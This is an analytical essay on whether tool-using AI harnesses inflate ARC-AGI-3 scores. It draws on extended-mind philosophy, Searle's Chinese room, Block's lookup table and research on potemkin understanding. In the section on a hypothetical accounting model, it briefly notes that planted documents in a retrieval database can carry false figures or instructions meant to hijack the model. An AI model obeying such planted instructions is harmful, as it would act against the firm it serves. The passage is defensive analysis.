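*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness. After each action, the harness adds the model's plan, its move and the resulting board to a text file, without condensing or discarding anything. The model can search this file with ordinary text commands or Python programs it writes itself, even when the file exceeds 100,000 lines.

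When given an interpreter, Astra wrote a different set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the rules and searched for a plan. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one that checked its predictions against what happened. Unlike HuggingGPT, Astra built its own library of tools as it learned the game.

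ARC Prize regards PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The foundation's human testers had no interpreter or scratch pad, so a score earned with both can't show that the model matches them under the same conditions. ARC Prize does not rule out code elsewhere, and the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

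Fox and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effect of memory from the effect of code. They compared PRO-LONG with an agent that had the same coding tools but no automatic log. On the public games, the log raised the average scores of three models by between 15.7 and 21.0 points, so complete memory helped models that could already run code. Scores also rose as the researchers gave the models more powerful ways to search the log, so code helped the models use their memory. Extra note-taking tools added little.

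The log also did about as well as a more elaborate form of delegation. In Arcgentica, a harness from Symbolica AI, the main model never plays the game itself but passes the work to four subagents, which explore the game, form theories, test them and solve the levels. With Opus 4.6, Arcgentica scored 39.0% on the public games and PRO-LONG scored 42.4%. The difference is too small to show that PRO-LONG is better, especially since Arcgentica's developers released only one run per game. But both scores are far above the 0.5% that Opus 4.6 scored in the official test, which used other games.

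Some of the highest scores come from companies with harnesses to promote. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level when it could search files and run shell commands and Python. Strands offers the software kit it used, which borrows PRO-LONG's design, and no independent tester appears to have checked the result. The company compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but it almost certainly ran the public games, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on those as evidence of progress toward AGI. Strands says the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official test uses 55 others. *Schema* (2026), a paper about another harness, confirms that ARC Prize does not release the non-public games for general academic use.

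### Amnesia or a fair test

OpenAI's argument, applied to Astra, is that the Standard harness replaces the model's memory of what it tried and why with written notes. The human testers had no written notes, but they could remember what they had tried and why throughout an attempt, which lasted a median of 7.4 minutes. By this argument, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

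ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. Choosing what to record takes intelligence, and Astra did it well. It invented a compact notation for object positions, rules and its unfinished plans, which ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. Another advantage of notes is that anyone can read them, while testers can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

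The argument from amnesia seems stronger when the question is whether Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, because that definition compares a machine with people. Keeping a train of thought for a few minutes isn't outside help in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and colleagues would object to using a long context in place of long-term memory, but these games don't require a player to remember anything for days.

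The Standard harness is still better for comparing models, because it is the same for all of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score was therefore about eight times its predecessor's even without the adapter, so the harness can't account for the whole improvement.

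Press reports disagree about whether other developers can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and out of reach for rival developers. The Next Web reports that it uses documented features available to any developer who pays for OpenAI's models. That account fits better with ARC Prize's policy, under which any company's memory features can qualify. The Next Web also contrasts the assembled system that scored 99.9% with the model OpenAI sells, but this is less convincing because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

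Neither harness can show how much practice a model had before the test. Keeping the games private prevents a developer from training on those exact games, but not on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the prompt hadn't explained which number stood for which colour.

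There is some evidence of the same problem with Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. The Decoder notes that these results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove that it happened. A similar doubt applies to Astra, and it matters more for Chollet's theory than the choice of harness does. A system that has practised on thousands of similar games may need few actions in a new one without being an efficient learner.

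### Whether to call it AGI

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that in a few years people would probably look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added. He did not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, and mentioned the different harness only in a footnote. It also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize did not extend that claim beyond the benchmark. When it released the games, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people learn to do has neither.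 Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

This refusal is consistent with the foundation's definition. Astra met ARC Prize's standard for beating the benchmark, which was human-level efficiency in games the model had not seen. But success in 55 games is weak evidence that it could do the same for "any skill".

Some critics also distrusted OpenAI's figures. Fortune found that the company had changed several published scores after the launch, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused it of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's draft for reporters gave 98.6%, while the public announcement gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so the change may reflect only OpenAI's practice of reporting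 the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs makes a model look better, but the lowest score here was 96.7%.

Evidence about paid work was less favourable. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks, so whether Astra met the Charter's standard remained open. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and Astra ranked well below Sol. At launch, Astra only matched Sol on the firm's general index, though the firm replaced that version with a harder one the next day.

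Other companies soon caught up on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table has no column for the harness, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models still do badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on the games, though it scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 81.7% on their successor.

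## Otto's notebook: when an outside resource is part of a mind

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over whether a harness that preserves a model's train of thought gives it outside help. Philosophers have had a similar argument about people since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. If they are right, a tester can't assume that a model's abilities are only what its network can do alone.

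Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, start with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. She can rotate a shape in her imagination in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and the button does the same job.

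This comparison follows a general rule called the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. The principle depends on functionalism, which *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) describes as the view that the role a mental state plays determines what kind of state it is, whatever it is made of.

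### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and also walks to 53rd Street.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. Saying that he only believed the notebook contained the address would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of his behaviour, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st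 Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so on their view the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate for part of his mind:

- Routine use: when the notebook has relevant information, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get the information without difficulty.
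- Trust: he accepts what he reads automatically.
- Earlier endorsement: he consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers question only whether earlier endorsement is necessary, because people may be able to acquire beliefs without noticing. None of the conditions has to hold perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep.

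They also consider an argument that resembles the case for testing the bare model. On this view, which they call the "Naked Mind", real thinking uses only the resources a person can bring to any task anywhere, and a pocket calculator is an add-on. They agree that this portable package is worth studying in its own right. But they reply that people could carry calculators everywhere, as engineers once carried slide rules on their belts. A memory module that a person plugged into her brain only when she needed it would also be part of her thinking while it was there. They conclude that what matters is whether the resource is reliably available.

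### Objections to the extended mind

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one. Their chapter and Clark's reply are both in the collection *The Extended Mind*, edited by Menary (2010). They mock inferring the second from the first by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. The heart is closely coupled to the kidneys, since it pumps the blood they clean, but it doesn't filter anything.

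Clark replies that his view doesn't require the pencil itself to think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. In his view, the connection makes the notebook available to Otto, and the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does makes it part of his mind. This answers the riddle, but Clark still needs to explain which roles are mental.

Adams and Aizawa have such an account. They hold that thinking involves states with meaning of their own, whereas the ink in a notebook means something only because people have agreed on how to read it. Clark has answered that solving a problem by picturing overlapping circles is surely thinking, even though the circles' meaning is also a convention. The criterion is hard to apply to a language model because philosophers dispute whether even the network's internal states have meaning of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein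 (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine several theories of representation and conclude that they do. If that conclusion is wrong, the criterion would exclude the network along with its tools, and an examiner could not use it to separate the two.

A second worry is that the mind would grow to include everything a person uses, such as the phone book, the library and the internet. Clark and Chalmers set their conditions to prevent this. They would be much less willing to credit Otto with a belief if he had looked up the address once in a guidebook, and they expect the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people. Technology has weakened that reply since 1998, because many people now consult a phone for almost everything and usually trust the result. The remaining safeguard is the condition that the person has already endorsed the information. Nobody has endorsed every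 page a search engine could return, but this is the one condition Clark and Chalmers were prepared to give up.

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that people depend heavily on notebooks and calculators but denies that these tools become part of their minds. He prefers the view that thinking is *embedded* in its surroundings, which explains the same behaviour and changes less of what psychologists already believe. He also points out that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, someone who has learned to pair "table" with "river" finds it harder to learn a new partner for "table", while Otto can write down the second pair as easily as the first.

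A functionalist can answer that these are quirks of human memory, not requirements for memory in general. A Martian whose old memories never interfered with new ones would still remember things. Wilson and Clark also argue in *How to Situate Cognition* that outside resources are useful largely because they work differently from the brain and complement it. Rupert's argument is stronger as a warning to scientists. Otto and Inga reach the museum in the same way only when their actions are described in general terms, and a psychologist who treated notebooks and brains as one kind of memory would find few detailed laws that applied to both. Few would apply to both a language model's training and its saved files, either.

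I doubt any observation could settle the dispute between Rupert and Clark, because both predict that Otto gets to the museum with his notebook and gets lost without it. They disagree about which description is more useful, and the answer may depend on whether someone wants to predict what Otto will do or treat his disease.

### Temp and the thermometer

Even if the notebook is not part of Otto's mind, he might still deserve credit for finding the museum. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, care about credit because many of them think a person knows something only if she got it right through some ability of her own.

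Duncan Pritchard describes a man called Temp, whose job is to record the temperature of a room. Temp reads a thermometer on the wall, which is broken and fluctuates at random. But a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that, whenever Temp looks, the room is as warm as the thermometer shows. The temperatures Temp writes down are therefore always correct, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. A good method normally makes a person's beliefs fit the facts, but Temp's beliefs are correct because the helper changes the room to match them.

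Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, argues that the lesson of such cases is compatible with extended minds. A reliable way of forming beliefs can give someone knowledge if it is properly integrated with the rest of her thinking and her success is significantly creditable to her own cognitive agency. The process doesn't have to take place entirely inside her head. Otto can meet these conditions because he compiled the notebook, keeps it up to date and would presumably notice if its addresses began leading him to the wrong places.

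Pritchard sets a higher standard for cognitive achievement than for knowledge, requiring that the success be *primarily* due to the thinker's ability. A visitor who asks a sensible-looking local the way to the station can come to know the way. Choosing whom to ask took some ability, but most of the credit belongs to the local, so the visitor's knowledge is not a cognitive achievement.

Suppose the same language model is run in two harnesses that use the same arithmetic program. One harness recalculates every product the model writes and silently replaces the wrong ones. The other provides the program as a calculator and lets the model decide when to use it. Both systems get every product right. The model with the silent corrector is in Temp's position, because its wrong answers become right through no ability of its own. The model with the calculator has at least recognized that it needed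 a calculation and called the tool. A score on multiplication questions would not distinguish the two systems, but a word problem probably would, because it does not state which product to calculate.

### Digital Andy

Most of the philosophical literature is about people. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model can be extended too, and built a system called Digital Andy to find out. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and split them into 7,931 paragraphs. A separate model converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, an app converts it the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs and sends them with the question to GPT-3.5, which writes the answer in Clark's voice.

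The database made a visible difference. When asked who Otto was, GPT-3.5 with its ordinary instructions mentioned the name's Germanic origin, while Digital Andy described the man with the notebook. But GPT-3.5 also gave the right answer without the database when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so its training had evidently covered some of the same material. Smart and colleagues don't think this overlap matters. If Inga used a notebook for addresses she could also remember, the notebook would still guide her whenever she relied on it. The important question is whether the model uses the passages, and in some cases it clearly did. It could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app fetched single paragraphs instead of whole sections.

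Paul Smart and his two co-authors nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, because the app starts every search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the model receives whatever the app has found. The app also calls the model, so one could equally describe the model as an extension of the app. A note in the article attributes the conclusion to Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three don't all agree on how much this problem matters. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* similarly distinguishes a language model from software that contains one.

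The disagreement is understandable, because people don't start all their own memory searches either. A smell can bring back a name that a person wasn't trying to remember, and the name still comes from that person's memory. Requiring a model to request every item therefore seems too strict. A weaker requirement, that the model have some control over what it stores or looks up, would still exclude Digital Andy. Smart and colleagues point out that newer systems avoid the problem, since a model can now call a calculator, or search when it estimates that its own answer would be poor. They leave open whether such systems are extended, and whether extension is a route to AGI.

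### People extended by AI

Two other works on AI and extended minds are mainly about extending people. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of basic human nature, and recommends judging the threats and promises of AI with that in mind. If a doctor makes better diagnoses with a chatbot, the extended mind is the doctor's, and her success doesn't show that the chatbot is generally intelligent.

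In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold also focus on people, but they say their definition could apply to AI systems. They define a cognitive extender as something external that improves thinking through close coupling, where the whole improvement is lost when the extender is gone. They write A[E] for a thinker A extended by E, and distinguish this from three other arrangements, in which A and E collaborate as separate agents, E replaces A, or A learns to do what E does and no longer needs it.

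Their example is translation. Someone who sends off a novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the work. If she gives a program the easy sentences, translates the difficult ones herself and corrects the program's mistakes, the program extends her. If she picks up its better phrases until she can do without it, she has internalized them. Toolformer's improvement on arithmetic problems can be divided in the same way. Most of it vanished when the researchers disabled the model's tools, which fits extension, but about 5 percentage points remained, and those look like internalization.

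Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that an extender must lack autonomy, since otherwise it and its user are collaborating. That condition hardly matters for notebooks, but it matters for a language model that can call on other models and on people.

### Five resources for one model

Suppose a language model keeps a small firm's accounts for several months. It writes notes about the clients, searches a database of the firm's contracts, uses a calculator, sends photos of receipts to another company's model, which reads them, and can email a tax lawyer. It decides when to use each of these, except that the harness automatically puts its notes in its input. Clark and Chalmers required *conscious* endorsement, which a model may be incapable of, so the table records only whether the model itself accepted the information earlier. The judgements are this report's own applications of the two accounts to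 an invented case.

| Resource | Routine use | Easy access | Trust | Earlier endorsement | Credit for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | yes | yes | yes | yes | mainly the model's |
| Retrieval database | for contracts | if the search works | only with care | no | shared with whoever wrote the documents |
| Calculator | yes | yes | yes | no, each result is new | shared, depending on how hard the problem was to set up |
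| Another company's model | for receipts | while the company offers it | depends on checking | no | mainly the other model's |
| Human expert | no | no | usually | no | mainly the expert's |

Only the notes meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The model chose what to record, as Astra did in its games, and it relies on the record much as Otto does. But the notes could stop meeting the conditions if the developer installs a newer model, because the new network would be using notes that it never endorsed. A defender could reply that the accounting system as a whole has continued, but that extends the boundary to include the harness.

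Dropping the condition of earlier endorsement changes the result most. The calculator then qualifies, and the database might too. But that condition may not be relevant to the calculator, because Clark and Chalmers proposed their list for *beliefs*, and the model has no belief about 48,271 × 9,364 before it does the calculation. Their Tetris argument is about *processes* and needs only the parity principle and reliable access. By that standard, a calculator can be part of how the system thinks even if it stores none of the system's beliefs.

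The database is a doubtful case because the model can't safely trust everything in it. Anyone who can add a document can plant a false figure or an instruction meant to hijack the model. The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a similar argument about people: others can tamper with a shared environment, so sensible agents stay on guard. Parsell (2005) found his argument persuasive in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*. A well-designed accounting model should check a surprising contract before acting on it, which makes the contract less like Otto's notebook.

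On the credit account, by contrast, checking counts in a model's favour, because a model that compares a contract with the client's past payments has done more to earn its success than one that copies the first figure it finds. The two accounts are compatible if trust means accepting information by default while staying alert to signs of trouble. People treat their own memories this way, rarely verifying them but doubting a remembered address if they find a car park there.

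How much credit the accounting model deserves for the receipt reader's work depends on how closely the two models work together. If the accounting model sends off a batch of photographs and accepts the figures, it has outsourced the job and deserves no more credit than the visitor who asked for directions. If it compares each figure with the bank statement and sends doubtful receipts back with a question, the receipt reader begins to look like an extender, and more of the credit for accurate accounts belongs to the accounting model. The other company can still change or withdraw its product at any time, which makes easy access less certain than it is with a calculator inside the harness.

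The lawyer fails on routine use and access, because the model writes to her a few times a year and she takes two days to answer. Being a person doesn't exclude her, since Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mind could not include part of another's. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. Paul Smart has proposed the reverse arrangement, in which people extend a machine's thinking, and *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents it as a possible source of new designs for intelligent systems. A lawyer who was always on call might therefore meet all of Clark and Chalmers's criteria except earlier endorsement. She would still be an autonomous partner on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, and the credit for the tax advice would still be mostly hers. For a definition of AGI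 that compares machines with people, credit is a better guide than those criteria, because otherwise a machine could match human experts by employing them.

These conditions divide resources differently from the tests in use. Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery bans retrieval from both a model's own notes and other people's documents, although the notes are much more plausibly part of the model's memory.

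## Searle's Chinese room: whether general intelligence requires understanding

A system that includes a calculator can deserve credit for using it, but that doesn't show that the system understands what it is doing. Some people would not call a machine generally intelligent without understanding, however well it performed. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that running a computer program can never be enough for understanding.

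In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) aimed the argument at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

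### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him batches of Chinese text, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules, copies out other Chinese symbols and passes them back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what the words mean only in English.

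The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

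In Searle's terms, the program has syntax (rules about form) but no semantics (meaning). He also assumes that processes in the brain cause understanding, and infers that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand. He accepts that machines can think, since he considers people to be machines that think, and leaves open whether something with a different chemistry could think too.

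Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly, so his thought experiment can't refute a definition of AGI based on performance. He could agree that a machine outperforms people at most paid work, which OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI, and still say it understands nothing. His argument matters only if the definition of AGI includes understanding. It also doesn't provide a way to test for understanding, because a machine that didn't understand Chinese could get the same marks on every Chinese exam as one that did.

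Searle also denies that tools have understanding. People say that an adding machine "knows how" to add, but he regards this as a metaphor that comes naturally because tools serve human purposes. He contrasts the machine's complete lack of understanding with his own partial understanding of German. On his view, neither a language model nor a calculator connected to it understands anything.

### What counts as the system

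The most common answer is the systems reply. Its supporters accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Similarly, a composite system can multiply although its language model can't.

The verdict on the room, like the verdict on a language model with a calculator, depends on which parts someone judges together. The man corresponds to a computer's processor, which carries out instructions, and the rule book corresponds to the trained network. A language model running on a computer therefore corresponds to the whole room, not just to the man. Anyone who accepts the systems reply could credit the model with understanding even without tools.

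Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the stored symbols, does every step in his head and leaves the room. The entire system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it contains nothing that isn't in him.

That conclusion doesn't follow automatically, since part of a system can have an ability that the rest lacks. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The program runs entirely inside the laptop, but it can play a game that the laptop's own operating system can't open. Likewise, the man could contain a system that understands Chinese without understanding it himself.

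Searle considered a version of this objection and replied that the two systems in the man would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which. He added that his stomach might also understand things if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding.

Searle accuses his opponents of begging the question, since their only evidence that the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers. The criticism is fair, but his claim that the Chinese system knows only about squiggles also assumes what he set out to prove. The man's ignorance of Chinese shows that one component of the system doesn't understand the language. Both sides need an account of what understanding is to decide whether the whole system does.

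### Cameras and an octopus

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot, where it could receive signals from a camera and move mechanical arms and legs. Its symbols would then be linked to the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle notes that they already concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

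In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT was in a similar position when it described the tiger from text alone. But if meaning depends on the right causal connection between a symbol and the world, the combined system may have that connection even if the part handling the symbols cannot examine it. Searle's answer again depends on what the man knows, so it is no more conclusive against the robot than against the room.

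In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an early version of the sceptical case about language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages usually follow which, though it has never seen the things they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one islander. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

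Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus eventually gives bad answers, so performance could count against Bender and Koller's claim. Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But they have learned from far more text than two islanders would exchange, often along with pictures, so their success doesn't show that the octopus would have succeeded. Their success does make failure on unfamiliar requests a less reliable sign that a model lacks understanding.

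### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block challenged the idea that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence. He used his lookup-table machine as a counterexample to a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything someone might type.

In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, then keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block suggests that the programmers might write the answers his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, but he says it "has the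 intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance.

The table would be enormous. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

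(10¹⁵)^100 = 10^1500.

A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences can then vary, which leaves (10¹⁵)^50 = 10^750 possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. Even if each particle could store one reply, the programmers would run out of space at the sixth question, which needs 10⁹⁰ replies.

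Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible. A definition of what intelligence *is* must hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let a table of any size fit inside a head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

A defender of the definition could add that the machine must avoid exponential growth in its search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, regarded avoiding that growth as the task of intelligence. Block points out that this requirement restricts how the machine works inside, so a defender who adds it concedes that behaviour alone is not enough.

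His challenge therefore still works as an objection to a claim about what "intelligence" means, but it is a much weaker guide to real machines. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, which is too small to hold a table of conversations. If it responds sensibly on almost any subject, it must be exploiting regularities in language or in the world. Good behaviour from a machine of known size is therefore better evidence of intelligence than good behaviour alone, though it isn't proof, because the regularities might still be shallow.

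The Charter is also a practical standard for OpenAI, not a theory of intelligence. Someone who uses it that way can accept that the table would count as AGI if it were built, while pointing out that nobody can build it.

### Borrowed chess moves

Another of Block's examples is physically easy to arrange. Jones, who is not a chess player, plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other. Jones will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, which would be impressive for an amateur. Anyone who learned his method would stop thinking of him as a chess genius.

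Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the extent that it echoes another system's intelligence. This is a better test of delegation than the impossible table, because a language model that sends every chess position to Stockfish and repeats the answer is acting much as Jones did. The case is different if the model can explain the purpose of the move or detects that it sent Stockfish the wrong position, since Jones could do neither.

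A calculator differs from the table because its designers gave it a method for working out products, whereas the table's programmers wrote down each answer. Block accepts that a machine can have intelligence of its own if its makers equip it with general ways to learn and solve problems, but a calculator's method is far too narrow for that.

### Understanding as control

Block thinks that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing but admits he can't say much about what this is. The philosopher Alison Hills offers an account of understanding that is easier to use in a test. She says someone who understands why something is true has a kind of "cognitive control" over the reasons for it. The person can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same for a similar case with different facts.

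In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) cite Hills to support the idea that understanding helps people deal with new circumstances. A memorized explanation is less useful because it may no longer apply when the details change.

Suppose a student uses a calculator to find the cost of carpeting a room 6.4 metres long and 3.7 metres wide, at £28 per square metre. She gets an area of 23.68 square metres and a cost of £663.04. She shows cognitive control if she can explain why the area is the length times the width. She also shows it if she can handle an L-shaped room. If a corner measuring 2 metres by 1.5 metres is missing, she should subtract 3 square metres, which reduces the cost to £579.04. And if she types 64 instead of 6.4, she should realize that £6,630.40 is far too much for a room of that size.

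The student can do all this without multiplying on paper or knowing what happens inside the calculator. Understanding the carpet problem includes knowing when and why to multiply, but not how a chip does it. An engineer who designs the chips might still get the L-shaped room wrong. The student's success also doesn't show that she understands long multiplication. A teacher would have to test that separately, perhaps by asking why carrying a digit works.

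An examiner can apply the same tests to a language model that delegates its arithmetic to a calculator. She can change the shape of the room, ask the model to explain its method, or make the calculator return an absurd result. If the model passes, by Hills's standard it understands why the problem calls for multiplication, even though the calculator did the multiplying.

But the model can't get this credit if it delegates everything. If it sends the question "why multiply?" to another model and copies the reply, the examiner learns about the other model instead. She can easily allow a calculator, but she needs to know where the explanations come from.

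Hills's account is useful to an examiner, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument. Searle stipulated that the room's answers match a native speaker's, so the room would also give perfect explanations in Chinese and handle every altered case. Anyone who accepts his argument must hold that understanding requires something more than passing these tests, and no exam could detect that extra thing.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

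Real language models are less consistent than Searle's room. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the middle line wrong in every haiku she writes, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

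Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every relevant text into valid (1) and invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if a person who agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must have the correct interpretation, with no question to spare. A model has potemkin understanding if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*.

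The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge examples, produce examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

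Two further tests on nine models needed no human grading. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. In the other, a model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers.

| Test | Published rate | Actual share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
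| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognizing its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The published rates for the three tests with two possible answers are double the actual share of failures, so a rate of 1 means the models did no better than guessing. Of the three tests of use, only judging examples has its rate doubled. It therefore has the highest published rate of the three, although the models made fewer mistakes on it than on producing or editing examples.

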